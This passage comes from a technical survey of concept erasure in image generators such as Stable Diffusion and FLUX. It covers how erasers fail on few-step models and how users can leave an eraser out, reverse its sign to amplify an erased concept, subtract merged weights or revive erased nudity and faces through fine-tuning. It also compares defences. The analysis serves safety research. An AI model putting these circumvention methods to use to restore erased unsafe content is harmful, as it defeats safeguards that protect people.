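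SPM wasn't tested, but because its training target comes from ESD, a loaded SPM probably works mainly by avoidance too. Avoidance may be enough for a cooperative user who keeps SPM loaded, and it tends to do less damage to other pictures.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) took a small set of internal signals associated with a concept in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and added them to erased versions of the model during generation, without changing the erased models' weights or the prompts. Bicycles reappeared in 81% to 100% of test pictures, depending on the eraser, and nudity also returned often. Van Gogh's style returned in at most 15% of pictures and Monet's in none, but Georges Seurat's returned in more than half.

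These results don't prove that the erased models retained information about bicycles. Shi and colleagues point out that the added signals carry information from the original model, so the bicycle may come partly from those signals. The failures with Monet are also inconclusive, since other signals might have worked. Still, an eraser that suppresses a concept in ordinary pictures can leave the rest of the network able to draw it when given the right signal.

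### Newer and faster generators

Most of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5. There is less evidence for flow-matching models. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) describes them as lacking dedicated safety methods, although EraseAnything had already brought LoRA erasers to FLUX, a widely used family of such models. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) found that UCE suppressed most targets on FLUX but left traces of complex ones such as churches and petrol pumps. It excluded ESD as incompatible because ESD works on predicted noise, but ESD can work well once researchers adapt its formula to velocities.

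*Haste Makes Waste?* made that adaptation and tested ESD, EraseAnything and UCE on 1,000 prompts that were more explicit than those in I2P. It compared full models, which take 28 or 50 steps per picture, with few-step versions that developers had trained to imitate the full models in four steps. The table gives the share of pictures in which NudeNet found explicit nudity.

| Eraser | FLUX Dev | FLUX, few-step | SD 3.5 Large | SD 3.5 Turbo, few-step |
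|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 32.8% | 24.3% | 32.3% |
| ESD | 5.7% | 8.4% | 8.2% | 15.0% |
| EraseAnything | 8.2% | 16.3% | 14.8% | 29.9% |
| UCE | 21.1% | 27.8% | 18.5% | 22.5% |

Every eraser left more nudity in the few-step version than in the full model. EraseAnything, the LoRA eraser designed for flow matching, made almost no difference on SD 3.5 Turbo. Settings that users often control also affect how well an eraser works on a full model. With EraseAnything on FLUX Dev, cutting the steps from 50 to 16 raised the nudity rate from 8.2% to 10.0%.

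The average also understates how often a user would see an explicit picture, because many people generate several pictures and choose one. With EraseAnything on FLUX Dev, 25.5% of prompts produced at least one explicit picture in five attempts. The choice of detector affects the measured rate even more. For the same combination, Stable Diffusion's own safety checker flagged 45.5% of pictures, while NudeNet flagged 8.2%, so a provider that quotes a single rate should also say which detector produced it.

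Speed and erasure don't seem to conflict directly. *Haste Makes Waste?* found that the weight changes for the two goals point in almost unrelated directions, and it suggests two other causes. Heavily accelerated models are more sensitive to small changes in their weights or in the unfinished picture. SD 3.5 Turbo, for example, was about twice as sensitive as the full model. Many few-step models also have guidance trained into their weights. ESD's formula relies on the difference between the predictions with and without the concept's name, and the built-in guidance distorts that difference.

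Training the adapter on the full model and then loading it onto the few-step version worked better than training it directly on the few-step version, but not as well as erasure on the full model. This approach requires access to the full model, which some developers don't release. DICE, the same paper's method for few-step models, bases both its training examples and its protection of other pictures on how those models learned to generate. On FLUX Schnell, a few-step model whose full version is not public, DICE reduced the nudity rate to 4.6%, while none of the earlier erasers got below 16%.

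## Leaving the eraser out or reversing its sign

All the results so far come from erasers that stay loaded. A user who has the base model and controls which adapters load can set the eraser's scale to 0, which removes its effect. They can also make the scale negative, which may strengthen the style the developer wanted to remove.

### What omission restores

At scale 0, an SPM adds nothing to any layer, so every layer computes y = Wx, as in the base model. With the same prompt, starting noise and settings, the program generates the same picture as the base model. In the running example, the Van Gogh style strength goes from 0.1 back to 1.0.

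Leaving out an eraser file takes no search, training or skill, and it brings back everything the base model could draw. Attacks on edited weights are less reliable, because someone first has to find adversarial prompts, and those prompts don't always bring an erased concept back. A high score for resistance to adversarial prompts therefore doesn't measure protection against a user who can leave the file out.

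Users can also leave the eraser out by accident. Someone who reinstalls the software, switches to another program or copies a friend's settings may lose it and get no warning, because the generator works normally without it. A teacher who relies on an eraser for classroom pictures has to check that it is active after every such change.

Stable Diffusion's original filter for sexual images, its safety checker, had the same weakness. The generator didn't depend on it, so it still worked fully when users switched the filter off. Lyu and colleagues criticise this kind of screening as easy to circumvent. An SPM and other safeguards can back each other up on a service's own machines, but on a user's computer an SPM is as easy to remove as the checker was, even if other removable safeguards are added.

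### Restoration as a feature

Some researchers want erasure to be reversible. *TRACE* (2025), which trains a LoRA eraser for each concept, lists the ability to switch concepts on and off as a practical advantage. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Separable Multi-Concept Erasure from Diffusion Models*, give a commercial reason: a model's owner might erase several artists' styles, later regain the copyright to some of them, and want to restore only those.

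Removing the Van Gogh eraser won't fully restore Van Gogh's style if the Picasso and Cézanne erasers also damage it. To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues' method, SepME, constrains each eraser. It changes only the cross-attention weights that multiply the encoded prompt, and it chooses the Van Gogh change so that multiplying it by the encoding of "Picasso", "Cezanne" or an empty prompt gives zero. The Van Gogh eraser then has no effect on those prompts, and the same kind of constraint keeps the other two erasers from affecting "Van Gogh".

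To test this, Zhao and colleagues trained erasers for the three artists separately, applied all three, and then left out the one for Van Gogh. The table shows how often a classifier recognised his style in 250 pictures. It did so in all of the base model's pictures. The last row shows results for a simpler method of theirs without the constraint.

| Method | All three erasers applied | Van Gogh's eraser left out |
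|---|---|---|
| SepME | 31% | 96% |
| Concept Ablation | 0% | 64% |
| SepME without the constraint | 18% | 54% |

SepME restored the style almost completely, but it had also removed less of the style than the other methods when all three erasers were applied. Leaving out all three erasers would restore the base model exactly with any of these methods, so the constraint matters only to someone who wants to keep some concepts erased.

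Zhao and colleagues also warn that malicious users can easily remove plug-ins when a model's weights are public, and give this as a reason to change the weights instead. But SepME's separate changes are safe from removal only if the owner keeps them private. If the owner publishes the base weights and the three changes as separate files, any user can restore Van Gogh's style, whether or not they hold the copyright.

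### What a negative scale should do

In the running example, a scale of −1 raises the style strength from 1.0 to 1.9, but this describes only one number in one layer. SPM's training loss gives a more general prediction for the network's final output.

Let d be the difference that the target's name makes to the predicted noise:

d = e(target) − e(surrogate)

The base model's prediction for the target is e(surrogate) + d. Training pushes the prediction at scale 1 towards e(surrogate) − ηd. A fully trained eraser therefore changes the prediction by −(1 + η)d. If the change is proportional to the scale, the prediction at scale s is

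e(surrogate) + k × d, with k = 1 − s(1 + η)

The multiplier k shows how strongly the name "Van Gogh" pulls on the picture. Suppose again that the network predicts 0.4 for the surrogate and 0.5 for "Van Gogh", so d is 0.1. With η at its usual value of 1, the formula gives:

| Scale s | Multiplier k | Predicted noise | Effect of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | 0.1 | Pushes strongly away from the style |
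| 1 | −1 | 0.3 | Pushes away from the style |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | None |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Same as in the base model |
| −1 | 3 | 0.7 | Three times the normal pull |
| −2 | 5 | 0.9 | Five times the normal pull |

An ideal eraser already cancels the name at half strength, and any higher strength steers the picture away from Van Gogh. Reversing the eraser therefore triples the pull of his name instead of doubling it. An eraser trained with a higher η also becomes a stronger amplifier when reversed. With η at 3, a scale of −1 gives a k of 5.

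With an empty prompt as the surrogate, this has the same form as classifier-free guidance, which multiplies the same difference by α, so the two effects multiply. Lyu and colleagues generated their pictures with α at 7.5. If the prompt is just "Van Gogh" and the eraser doesn't change the prediction for an empty prompt, reversing the eraser has the same effect as raising α to 22.5. With a longer prompt, such as "a village in the style of Van Gogh", stronger guidance exaggerates the village as well as the style, while a reversed eraser should mainly exaggerate the style.

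The derivation also extends to methods other than SPM. ESD has the same target with an empty surrogate, and *Haste Makes Waste?* notes that many later fine-tuning methods reuse ESD's loss. When such a method stores its changes as an adapter, the same formula holds to a first approximation.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that training reached its target exactly, but SPM's anchoring loss limits the eraser's effect, and 3,000 training steps may not be enough. If the eraser achieves only 80% of the intended change, the prediction is 0.34 instead of 0.3 at scale 1, and 0.66 instead of 0.7 at scale −1.

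A bigger problem is assuming that the change is proportional to the scale. This is true of one layer with a fixed input, but each layer's output feeds into the next, with nonlinear operations along the way. After one denoising step, the picture is different, so the next step starts from a different input. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods that add and subtract weight changes, warns that the parts can interact in ways that linear arithmetic doesn't predict.

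Training also checks the eraser only at a positive scale. To see why this matters, add a curved term to the prediction:

prediction at scale s = 0.5 + a × s + b × s²

Training requires the prediction at s = 1 to be 0.3, so a + b must equal −0.2. Many pairs of values meet that condition, and each gives a different result at s = −1:

| a | b | Prediction at s = 1 | Prediction at s = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
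| −0.20 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| −0.05 | −0.15 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

All three erasers look equally good in training. Reversing the sign of the first amplifies Van Gogh's style as the simple formula predicts, and reversing the second amplifies it less. Reversing the third weakens the style, because the squared term keeps the same sign when the eraser's sign is reversed.

Golenderov, Mazyar and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to switch lamps on and off in photographs of rooms, and had to deal with the part of an adapter's effect that doesn't reverse when its scale is negated (*LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext*). For the adapter that switches lamps on, they ran the model with the adapter at a positive scale and at the equal negative scale, then subtracted one prediction from the other. This cancels the squared term, which is the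 same at both scales, and leaves the part that changes sign.

Even so, they trained a second adapter to switch lamps off instead of reversing the first, because a bright lamp can hide shadows and the original colours of objects, and the model has to reconstruct these when the lamp goes out. This objection to reversing an adapter is weaker for a Van Gogh eraser. The base model still contains what it learned about his style, so a reversed eraser doesn't have to reconstruct anything.

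Large scales cause problems whether the eraser is applied normally or with its sign reversed. *SACE* (2026) tested seven erasers on autoregressive generators, which build a picture in stages instead of removing noise, to find the scale at which each eraser removed the most before picture quality collapsed. For Van Gogh, the best scale ranged from 1 to 4 depending on the method. It also varied within ESD, from 3 when ESD changed only the cross-attention layers to 1 when it changed the other layers.

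*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) found a similar limit in image classifiers. It subtracted weight changes that represented a task, then measured accuracy on that task and two unrelated tests. Subtracting at half strength lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on the chosen task and by less than 2 on each unrelated test. At full strength, accuracy fell by 35 points on the chosen task and by 4.5 and 6.7 on the unrelated tests. Beyond full strength, accuracy on all three fell at about the same rate, so stronger subtraction made the model worse in general.

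A reversed eraser probably has a limited useful range too. Guidance of 22.5 is far above ordinary settings, and stronger guidance makes pictures less varied. A user who wants a somewhat stronger Van Gogh style would probably do better with a scale of −0.3, which gives a k of 1.6, than with −1.

### Evidence from related adapters

Nobody seems to have published measurements of a released eraser at a negative scale. Lyu and colleagues don't report such a test for SPM or mention reversal when they discuss misuse. The closest published example is p1atdev's Van Gogh eraser, which has sample pictures that include some at −1. The samples use two prompts, one for a Van Gogh self-portrait and one for a Monet landscape. Each prompt has only one random seed and the pictures aren't scored, so they illustrate reversal but can't show how reliably it works.

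In LECO, erasing and amplifying a concept differ by one line in the configuration file. That line takes the value "erase" or "enhance", which determines whether training pushes the model away from the concept or towards it. p1atdev also describes an adapter that adds cat ears to anime characters. At scales from 1 to 3 the ears always appear, and from −1 to −3 they never do. The result at negative scales is weak evidence that reversing the sign suppresses the ears, since a character would rarely have them unless the prompt asked for them.

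There is better evidence from adapters that developers designed to work in both directions. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, trained LoRAs for properties such as age, weather and how well cooked a dish looks. LECO's developer is one of the co-authors. The training target has almost the same form as an eraser's:

target = e(concept) + η × [e(more) − e(less)]

For a weather slider, "more" and "less" could be "stormy" and "sunny", so a positive scale would make the picture stormier and a negative scale would make it sunnier. Gandikota and colleagues also report that raising the scale strengthens the effect as much as retraining with a higher η would. The eraser formula implies something similar, because the scale s and 1 + η appear in it only as a product. Doubling the scale of an eraser trained with η = 1 should have the same effect as retraining it with η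 = 3.

Gandikota and colleagues made some of these sliders from pairs of pictures, training the adapter at both signs, with one picture of each pair for the negative direction and the other for the positive. One such slider increased the average size of people's eyes 2.75 times across its range. An SPM eraser gets no training at negative scales, so its reversed effect should be less dependable.

Ezra, Zisling and colleagues (2025) found in *FreeSliders* that even purpose-built sliders respond unevenly. Equal steps in scale can produce almost no change in one part of the range and a sudden jump in another. The scale at which a slider stops having a useful effect also differs between concepts. When they chose the range and step sizes separately for each concept, the average quality score of the original Concept Sliders rose from 2.26 to 3.11. Someone trying a reversed eraser would also have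 to find a suitable scale by trial and error.

Reversing the sign also works on whole sets of weights. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on tasks such as recognising cars and traffic signs, then subtracted the original weights from the trained ones to get a task vector for each task. Adding the vector to the original weights gives the trained model, and subtracting it should make the model worse at the task. The results below are averages over eight tasks for their largest classifier, with accuracy on ImageNet, a general test, as a control.

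| Change to the model | Accuracy on the eight tasks | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Task vector added | 94.0% | 72.6% |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Random vector of similar size | 60.9% | 72.9% |

The random vector had little effect, so the drop to 19% came from the direction of the change and not just its size. But Ilharco and colleagues removed a skill by reversing the training that taught it, whereas reversing an eraser means reversing training that suppresses a style in order to strengthen that style. That may be harder, because far fewer changes make a model better at something than make it worse.

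*Reverse LoRA*, a hobbyist's experiment by nomadoor, has the same limitation. nomadoor took a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on Van Gogh's style, subtracted it from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and extracted a LoRA from the difference. Applying this LoRA to the fine-tuned model removed the style and gave almost the same picture as Stable Diffusion 1.5. nomadoor concluded that an ordinary LoRA at a strength of −1 is the same as its reversed version at 1, which also follows from the arithmetic. The experiment removes an added style, so it doesn't test reversing an eraser.

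These results make it likely that a small negative scale strengthens the erased style in many cases. They don't show how much or how often it does so, or how much it damages the rest of the picture. A direct test would generate pictures from the same prompts at several scales on both sides of 0, count how many a classifier recognises as Van Gogh, and measure the change to pictures in other styles.

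### What reversal adds to omission

A user who leaves the eraser out already has a model that can draw in Van Gogh's style. Erasers such as SPM and ESD learn only from the base model's own predictions, with no pictures of the concept. Reversing an eraser's sign pushes the picture further along the direction d, which the base model already associates with the name. This may exaggerate the style, with thicker brushstrokes and more swirls, but the eraser file contains no new information about Van Gogh's paintings.

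Reversing an eraser therefore does little for a concept the base model has barely learned. If the training data included none of an obscure painter's work, the painter's name makes almost no difference to the model's predictions. Then d is close to zero, as is any multiple of it, and an eraser for that painter would be useless whether applied normally or reversed.

Users can also get a similar boost without an eraser by raising the guidance strength or describing the style in more detail. FreeSliders computes the difference between two prompts directly from the base model at each denoising step, without training or an adapter. Ezra and colleagues compared it with Concept Sliders on Stable Diffusion 1.4. FreeSliders covered a slightly wider range of each property and changed the rest of the picture less, but took 9.5 seconds instead of 6.5.

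A reversed eraser still has some advantages over these methods. It is a ready-made file, it adds no extra predictions at each step, and it can strengthen one part of a long prompt. In software without a runtime gate, it also acts on prompts that don't mention Van Gogh, so it might add some of his style to those pictures. SPM's gate would usually weaken this effect.

Reversing the eraser's sign can add more if the developer made the eraser from pictures. In *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) fine-tune Stable Diffusion to produce the concept, then subtract the resulting weight change from the original model. They chose this method because its effect doesn't depend on the prompt, whereas ESD mainly suppresses a style when the prompt contains the artist's name or something similar.

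If a developer published such a change as a separate eraser, anyone who added it instead of subtracting it would get a model fine-tuned on Van Gogh. At the right scale, this would be exactly the model the developer trained as an intermediate step. If that training included paintings the base model didn't know well, reversing the eraser could make the model better at imitating them, while leaving the eraser out would only give the user the base model. How the developer made the eraser therefore matters more than its size or format.

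Reversal also matters when a publisher has both merged the eraser into the weights and released it as a file. Users then can't leave the eraser out, but they can subtract it from the weights.

### Publishing erasers for dangerous concepts

Reversing an eraser for Van Gogh's style does little harm. Reversal is more dangerous for concepts that nobody should generate. Publishing an eraser for such a concept could help services and cooperative users, but it also gives everyone else a file that might amplify the concept when reversed.

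Publishing is easiest to justify for erasers that learn only from the base model's predictions. Such an eraser is useful only if the base model can already draw the concept, in which case the open base model is a bigger danger than the reversed file. Publishing also lets small services use the eraser without training their own, and lets outside researchers look for its failures.

Withholding the eraser file offers limited protection, because people can train an amplifier without it, using tools in the LECO family. p1atdev lists a graphics card with 8 GB of memory as the minimum, which many gaming computers have.

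One argument against publishing an eraser is that someone who would never train an adapter may still download one and reverse it by typing a minus sign. The missing measurements also matter, because if reversal makes a rare or unreliable result common, the file adds a real capability even though it contains no new information. When the eraser is trained on pictures of the concept, the argument that the base model already contains everything in the file no longer holds.

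This risk is hard to test safely because running an eraser for a dangerous concept at negative scale could produce the pictures it is supposed to prevent. Researchers could test erasers for artists' styles instead, comparing well-known artists with obscure ones, but the results might not apply to other kinds of concept.

Developers can reduce the dilemma by not training on pictures of the concept, or by giving the eraser file only to services that run models on their own machines. Restricting the file keeps it from people who would reverse the eraser, but also from individuals who would use it as intended. Some newer designs also make it harder to withhold only certain erasers. The hypernetwork from Sun and colleagues can generate erasers for all 14 of its training concepts, so a developer who wants to withhold one can't leave out a file and would probably have to retrain the network.

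The benefit of publishing an eraser depends on how many people will load it voluntarily, and the harm depends on what a few people can do by reversing its sign. Publishing is easy to justify for an eraser of an artist's style because the possible harm is so small. If the concept is dangerous, it makes more sense to give the file to services first, since they can force it to load without giving users a copy.

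## Merging the eraser into the model's weights

A publisher can stop users from leaving an eraser out, or reversing its sign, by releasing a model that already contains it. For each layer that the eraser changes, the publisher computes

W′ = W + sBA

and releases W′ instead of W. Suppose one number in W is 0.50 and the matching number in BA is −0.08. With s at 1, the published file contains 0.42, and nobody can tell from 0.42 alone how much of it came from the eraser. The user's software computes y = W′x, as it would for any other model.

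Merging gives every ordinary user the erased model by default. A teacher who reinstalls the software doesn't have to check that the eraser is still active, because any program that runs the model also runs the eraser. Merging also removes the extra time that separate SPMs add to each picture, since the merged weights W′ are the same size as the original weights W.

The publisher makes every choice once, for all users. If a Van Gogh eraser needs a scale of 2 but the publisher merges it at 1, users can't raise the scale.

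### Why the gate disappears

Fixed weights can't hold the multiplier γ from SPM's runtime gate, because γ changes with each prompt and W′ doesn't. After merging, the layer computes

y = Wx + s(v_reg · x) v_sig

The regulator v_reg still responds to the layer's input, so the eraser keeps some of its selectivity. But the publisher has to replace the gate γ with one number for all prompts. In the earlier example, the gate limited the damage to a Picasso to 0.06. Merging the eraser at a scale of 1 raises that damage to the full 0.2. Merging at 0.5 would reduce it to 0.1, but would leave the Van Gogh style at a strength of 0.55 instead of 0.1.

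The damage grows with the number of erasers. Suppose ten artist erasers would each take 0.05 from the Picasso at full strength. With gates at 0.3 they take 0.15 in total, but after merging they take the full 0.5. A publisher could keep the gates by shipping them as code, but the erasers would have to stay separate from the weights, and users could remove both. Designs such as *UnHype* and *HyperErase* generate a new LoRA for each prompt, so they have no single BA to merge.

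### How MACE fuses a hundred erasers

The best-known attempt to merge many erasers without this damage is MACE, short for mass concept erasure. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, used it to erase up to 100 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It works in three stages:

1. The text encoder mixes information about a concept into the other words of the prompt, and those words alone can be enough to produce the concept. MACE therefore starts by editing the cross-attention matrices that read the prompt. After the edit, the words around "airplane" have the same effect as they would around a generic substitute such as "sky".
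2. It trains a separate LoRA for each concept. The base model draws eight pictures of the concept, another program marks where the concept appears in them, and 50 training steps weaken the link between its name and those regions. Training concentrates on the later part of denoising, when a vague face turns into a particular person. This helps to erase Bill Clinton without also erasing Bill Murray.
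3. It fuses the LoRAs into one matrix, W*, by minimising

Σ ‖ W*e_i − (W_r + B_iA_i)e_i ‖² + λ Σ ‖ W*e_p − We_p ‖²

Here W_r is the matrix after the first stage, e_i stands for the encoded words of prompts about concept i, and e_p for the encoded text MACE should protect. The first sum pushes W*'s output for each concept's words towards the output that concept's own LoRA would give. The second preserves the original behaviour for protected text. A formula gives the best W* without further training.

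Fusion restores some of the selectivity that merging otherwise loses. The matrices that MACE edits take the encoded words as input, so a fixed matrix can still affect "Clinton" and "Murray" differently. Lu and colleagues tested this by erasing 100 celebrities and keeping 100 others, using an automatic celebrity detector to evaluate the results.

| Version | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised |
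|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| LoRAs combined as a weighted sum | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| LoRAs fused by the formula | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| Full MACE, with training focused on later denoising | 4.3% | 84.6% |

The weighted sum erased almost everyone, including people it should have kept. Full MACE did much better, but its balance between erasing and keeping worsened as the number of concepts rose from 10 to 100. Lu and colleagues expect difficulty with thousands. In *TILDE*'s later tests, MACE removed a style by nearly destroying the model, which suggests that MACE's good results depend on the concept and the settings.

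New requests for erasure also keep arriving after release. George, Murata and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, found that most methods collapse after three to five successive erasures in the same weights, while their own stayed stable for ten. A publisher who has kept W can avoid successive edits by merging the whole list into W each time, but users who have the previous release can keep using it.

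### When the original is public

People often present merging as the safeguard that suits models with open weights. Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues (*Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*) trained image generators not to print slurs and sexual words on signs and captions inside pictures. They changed the weights because users who run a model themselves can skip a filter on prompts or outputs.

This is a good argument against relying on filters, but anyone can still download the unedited version of SDXL, one of the generators tested. Likewise, a user given Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a Van Gogh eraser merged in can download the original model instead.

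If W is public, merging doesn't even hide the eraser:

W′ − W = sBA

In the example above, subtracting the original weight from the merged weight gives 0.42 − 0.50 = −0.08. A user who has both models can do this for every weight in every layer and recover the eraser at the scale the publisher chose, apart from tiny rounding errors. The user can then apply it to another model or reverse its sign.

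Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, found that the change in the weights can also reveal which concepts a publisher erased, even if the publisher never named them. The merged model could therefore expose the identities of any private individuals who had asked for their likenesses to be erased.

If the unerased base model is public, merging the eraser mainly changes the default. This is still useful because many people use whatever version a website or program offers them first. But merging takes an option away from a determined user only if the publisher never released the unerased base.

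### Recovering a base that nobody published

A publisher of a new model can keep the original weights W private and release only the merged weights W′. Someone who has only that file has the sum of W and the eraser, but not either one separately. If the publisher releases several merged models built on the same W, W becomes much easier to recover.

Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that it can be possible to reconstruct a base model from several models made by merging different LoRAs into it. They merged each of five publicly shared LoRAs from CivitAI into Stable Diffusion 1.5, then recovered the original weights from the merged models alone. Images from the recovered and original models differed by an average of 0.009 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, compared with 0.51 for a merged model left as it was. With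 eight variants of the language model Mistral-7B, they also undid training that had aligned it with human preferences.

The CivitAI LoRAs added subjects and styles instead of erasing them, but merging uses the same arithmetic either way. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence, and pointed out that publishers can't take a model back once people have downloaded it. At the time, they also knew of no major model family released in several variants aligned using LoRA, so they were warning about a practice that might spread.

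The warning applies to erasers. A publisher might offer one edition without living artists' styles, another without nudity and a third without cartoon characters, all made from the same private base model. Each edition looks safe by itself, but together they may reveal the base model.

A safer plan is to merge the essential erasers first and make every edition from the result. The weights shared by all editions then already include these erasers, so anyone who recovers them gets W′, not W. The same reasoning applies to LoRAs that users later merge into the published model. The plan works only if the publisher never releases another model made from the unerased base.

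Horwitz and colleagues studied only LoRA changes. They expect recovery to be hardest when training has changed all the weights freely, but they did not study that case.

### Harmless training can bring a concept back

Even if W stays secret, users can train W′ further. People often fine-tune open models to add a product, a pet or a drawing style. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether such ordinary fine-tuning undoes erasure. They applied seven erasing methods to Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the models on random images of the same general kind that showed nothing they had erased. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained on pictures of other celebrities.

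The table shows how often automatic classifiers found erased content before and after this training, for four of the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The objects were cars, ships and birds. "Unsafe content" covers self-harm, hate, violence and harassment.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0% → 100% | 32% → 88% |
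| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0% → 0% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

ESD's erasure of celebrities and objects almost vanished. UCE was stable, but it had removed little of the unsafe content. Some models also began to produce erased objects when prompted for something else, such as a car instead of an aeroplane.

Pictures of other celebrities can't teach a model what Jennifer Aniston looks like, so if her face returns after training on them, the information must have survived the erasure. *From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, gives cleaner evidence from image classifiers. Unlearning had reduced accuracy on the forgotten examples to about 50%, and training on only the remaining examples restored it to nearly 100%.

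Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified mathematical model. Erasing moves the weights in certain directions, and later training moves them in others. If the two sets of directions overlap at all, training in their model inevitably moves the weights part of the way back, by an amount that depends on the overlap. The celebrities may have returned so readily because training on other portraits changes the weights in many of the same directions as erasing them did.

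*The Illusion of Unlearning* (George and colleagues, 2025) followed the process in stages for Van Gogh's style. The researchers erased the style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained each resulting model on ten other styles, one at a time, roughly from most to least similar, with 50 pictures per style. A classifier checked 100 new pictures for Van Gogh's style. It had found the style in 98% of the original model's pictures.

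| Method | After erasure | After training on ten other styles |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 8% | 44% |
| SalUn | 15% | 70% |
| UCE | 31% | 53% |
| SPM | 73% | 75% |
| Receler | 0% | 13% |

SPM's erasure could not weaken much, because it had barely removed the style to begin with. Lyu and colleagues' own tests suggest a much stronger initial effect. A lower scale than the one they recommend for artists' styles might explain some of the gap. Receler, which did best, inserts small adapters and trains them to withstand adversarial prompts, but if the adapters remain separate parts of the network, a user may be able to remove them.

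The results of these experiments also depend heavily on what counts as a return. *The Illusion of Unlearning* requires both the classifier and the CLIP score to cross a threshold. By that rule, nudity never returned in the models erased with MACE and Receler, because their CLIP scores stayed low, even though the classifier's rate rose from 16% to 70% for MACE and from 0% to 61% for Receler. A publisher worried about nudity should look at those rates rather than at whether the rule counts a return. The exact rates are uncertain, though, because they come from only 20 prompts.

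Later work found similar results. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) used light fine-tuning to bring back objects that ESD and UCE had erased, so UCE's stability in the celebrity test doesn't hold in general. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports reversing several leading methods that erase by fine-tuning.

### What defences against relearning achieve

Meta-unlearning prepares a model for later training by simulating that training in advance. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, add a second objective to an ordinary erasing method. After each simulated round of training on the erased concept, they minimise

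−L_after(erased) − ζ [L_after(related) − L_before(related)]

L is the model's error in predicting noise. The first term rewards the model for remaining bad at the erased concept after the simulated training. The second rewards it for getting worse at related harmless concepts, such as skin when the erased concept is nudity. To a first approximation, the two terms slow relearning and make any progress on the erased concept damage the related ones. Someone who tries to restore nudity should end up with a model that draws people badly.

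Gao and colleagues tested the defence by fine-tuning erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on harmful and harmless pictures. The table shows how often versions erased with ESD produced nudity, on prompts for which the original model did so 97% of the time.

| Later training | ESD alone | ESD with meta-unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| 100 steps on harmful pictures | 21.8% | 13.4% |
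| 200 steps on harmful pictures | 30.3% | 23.9% |
| 300 steps on harmful pictures | 34.5% | 26.1% |
| 300 steps on harmless pictures | 14.8% | 4.2% |

The defence delayed deliberate relearning. The protected model needed 200 steps to reach roughly the level that the unprotected one reached after 100, which is a small obstacle for someone who has already decided to train the model. On a second harmful set, the rates after 300 steps were 53.5% without the defence and 38.0% with it.

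The defence was more useful against accidental relearning. After harmless training, the protected model's level was still lower than that of ESD alone before training. The pattern was similar for UCE, where the figure after harmless training was 26.8% without the defence and 4.2% with it.

In April 2026, Aladawi, Alam and Karray proposed another defence in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. After the erasure, they train the model for another 100 steps, restricting the changes to directions that don't affect a set of concepts resembling the erased one. This is meant to make it harder for later training to restore the erased concept. They estimate that it takes about six minutes on a consumer graphics card, compared with about two hours on a much larger card for meta-unlearning.

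The tests followed the staged design of *The Illusion of Unlearning* and counted a concept as revived once a classifier found it in 30% of pictures and the CLIP score had also recovered. When Van Gogh's style was erased with the version of ESD that leaves cross-attention unchanged, the defence lowered the classifier's peak rate from 71.4% to 28.6%. This counts as complete protection, though the rate is just below the 30% threshold. Golf balls still came back, but at the fourth stage instead of the first. With the cross-attention version of ESD, they came back at the fourth stage with or without the defence.

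Aladawi and colleagues write that later training "cannot undo the achieved erasure", but their own results for golf balls contradict this. Their experiments used only harmless pictures, so they don't show what happens when someone trains the model on Van Gogh's paintings. Aladawi and colleagues criticise meta-unlearning because it might damage a model during legitimate training as well. Gao and colleagues saw no such damage after 100 steps on harmless pictures, so the objection is so far mostly theoretical.

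*Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) takes the opposite approach and keeps the eraser out of the weights. It trains the eraser as a separate LoRA, removes it while the user fine-tunes the model so that the new training can't weaken it, and puts it back afterwards. This suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers on its own servers, or a cooperative user who doesn't want to lose the eraser by accident. It fails with an uncooperative user, because nothing makes that user put the LoRA back.

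Merging an eraser into the model's weights makes it hard to leave out, but the eraser can fade when people adapt the model. Keeping it separate lets it survive adaptation but makes it easy to leave out, so a publisher has to decide which problem matters more.

### Filtering the training data instead

Erasing is meant to approximate a model trained from scratch without the unwanted material, which George and colleagues call the gold standard in the *TILDE* paper. The main advantage of such a model over a merged one is that no unerased version exists, so nobody can leak the original weights or reconstruct them from several editions. Harmless training also can't revive something the model never learned.

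Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in late 2022. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, said this was to protect against child abuse. He argued that an open model must not be trained on both sexual images and pictures of children, so the company had to remove one of the two.

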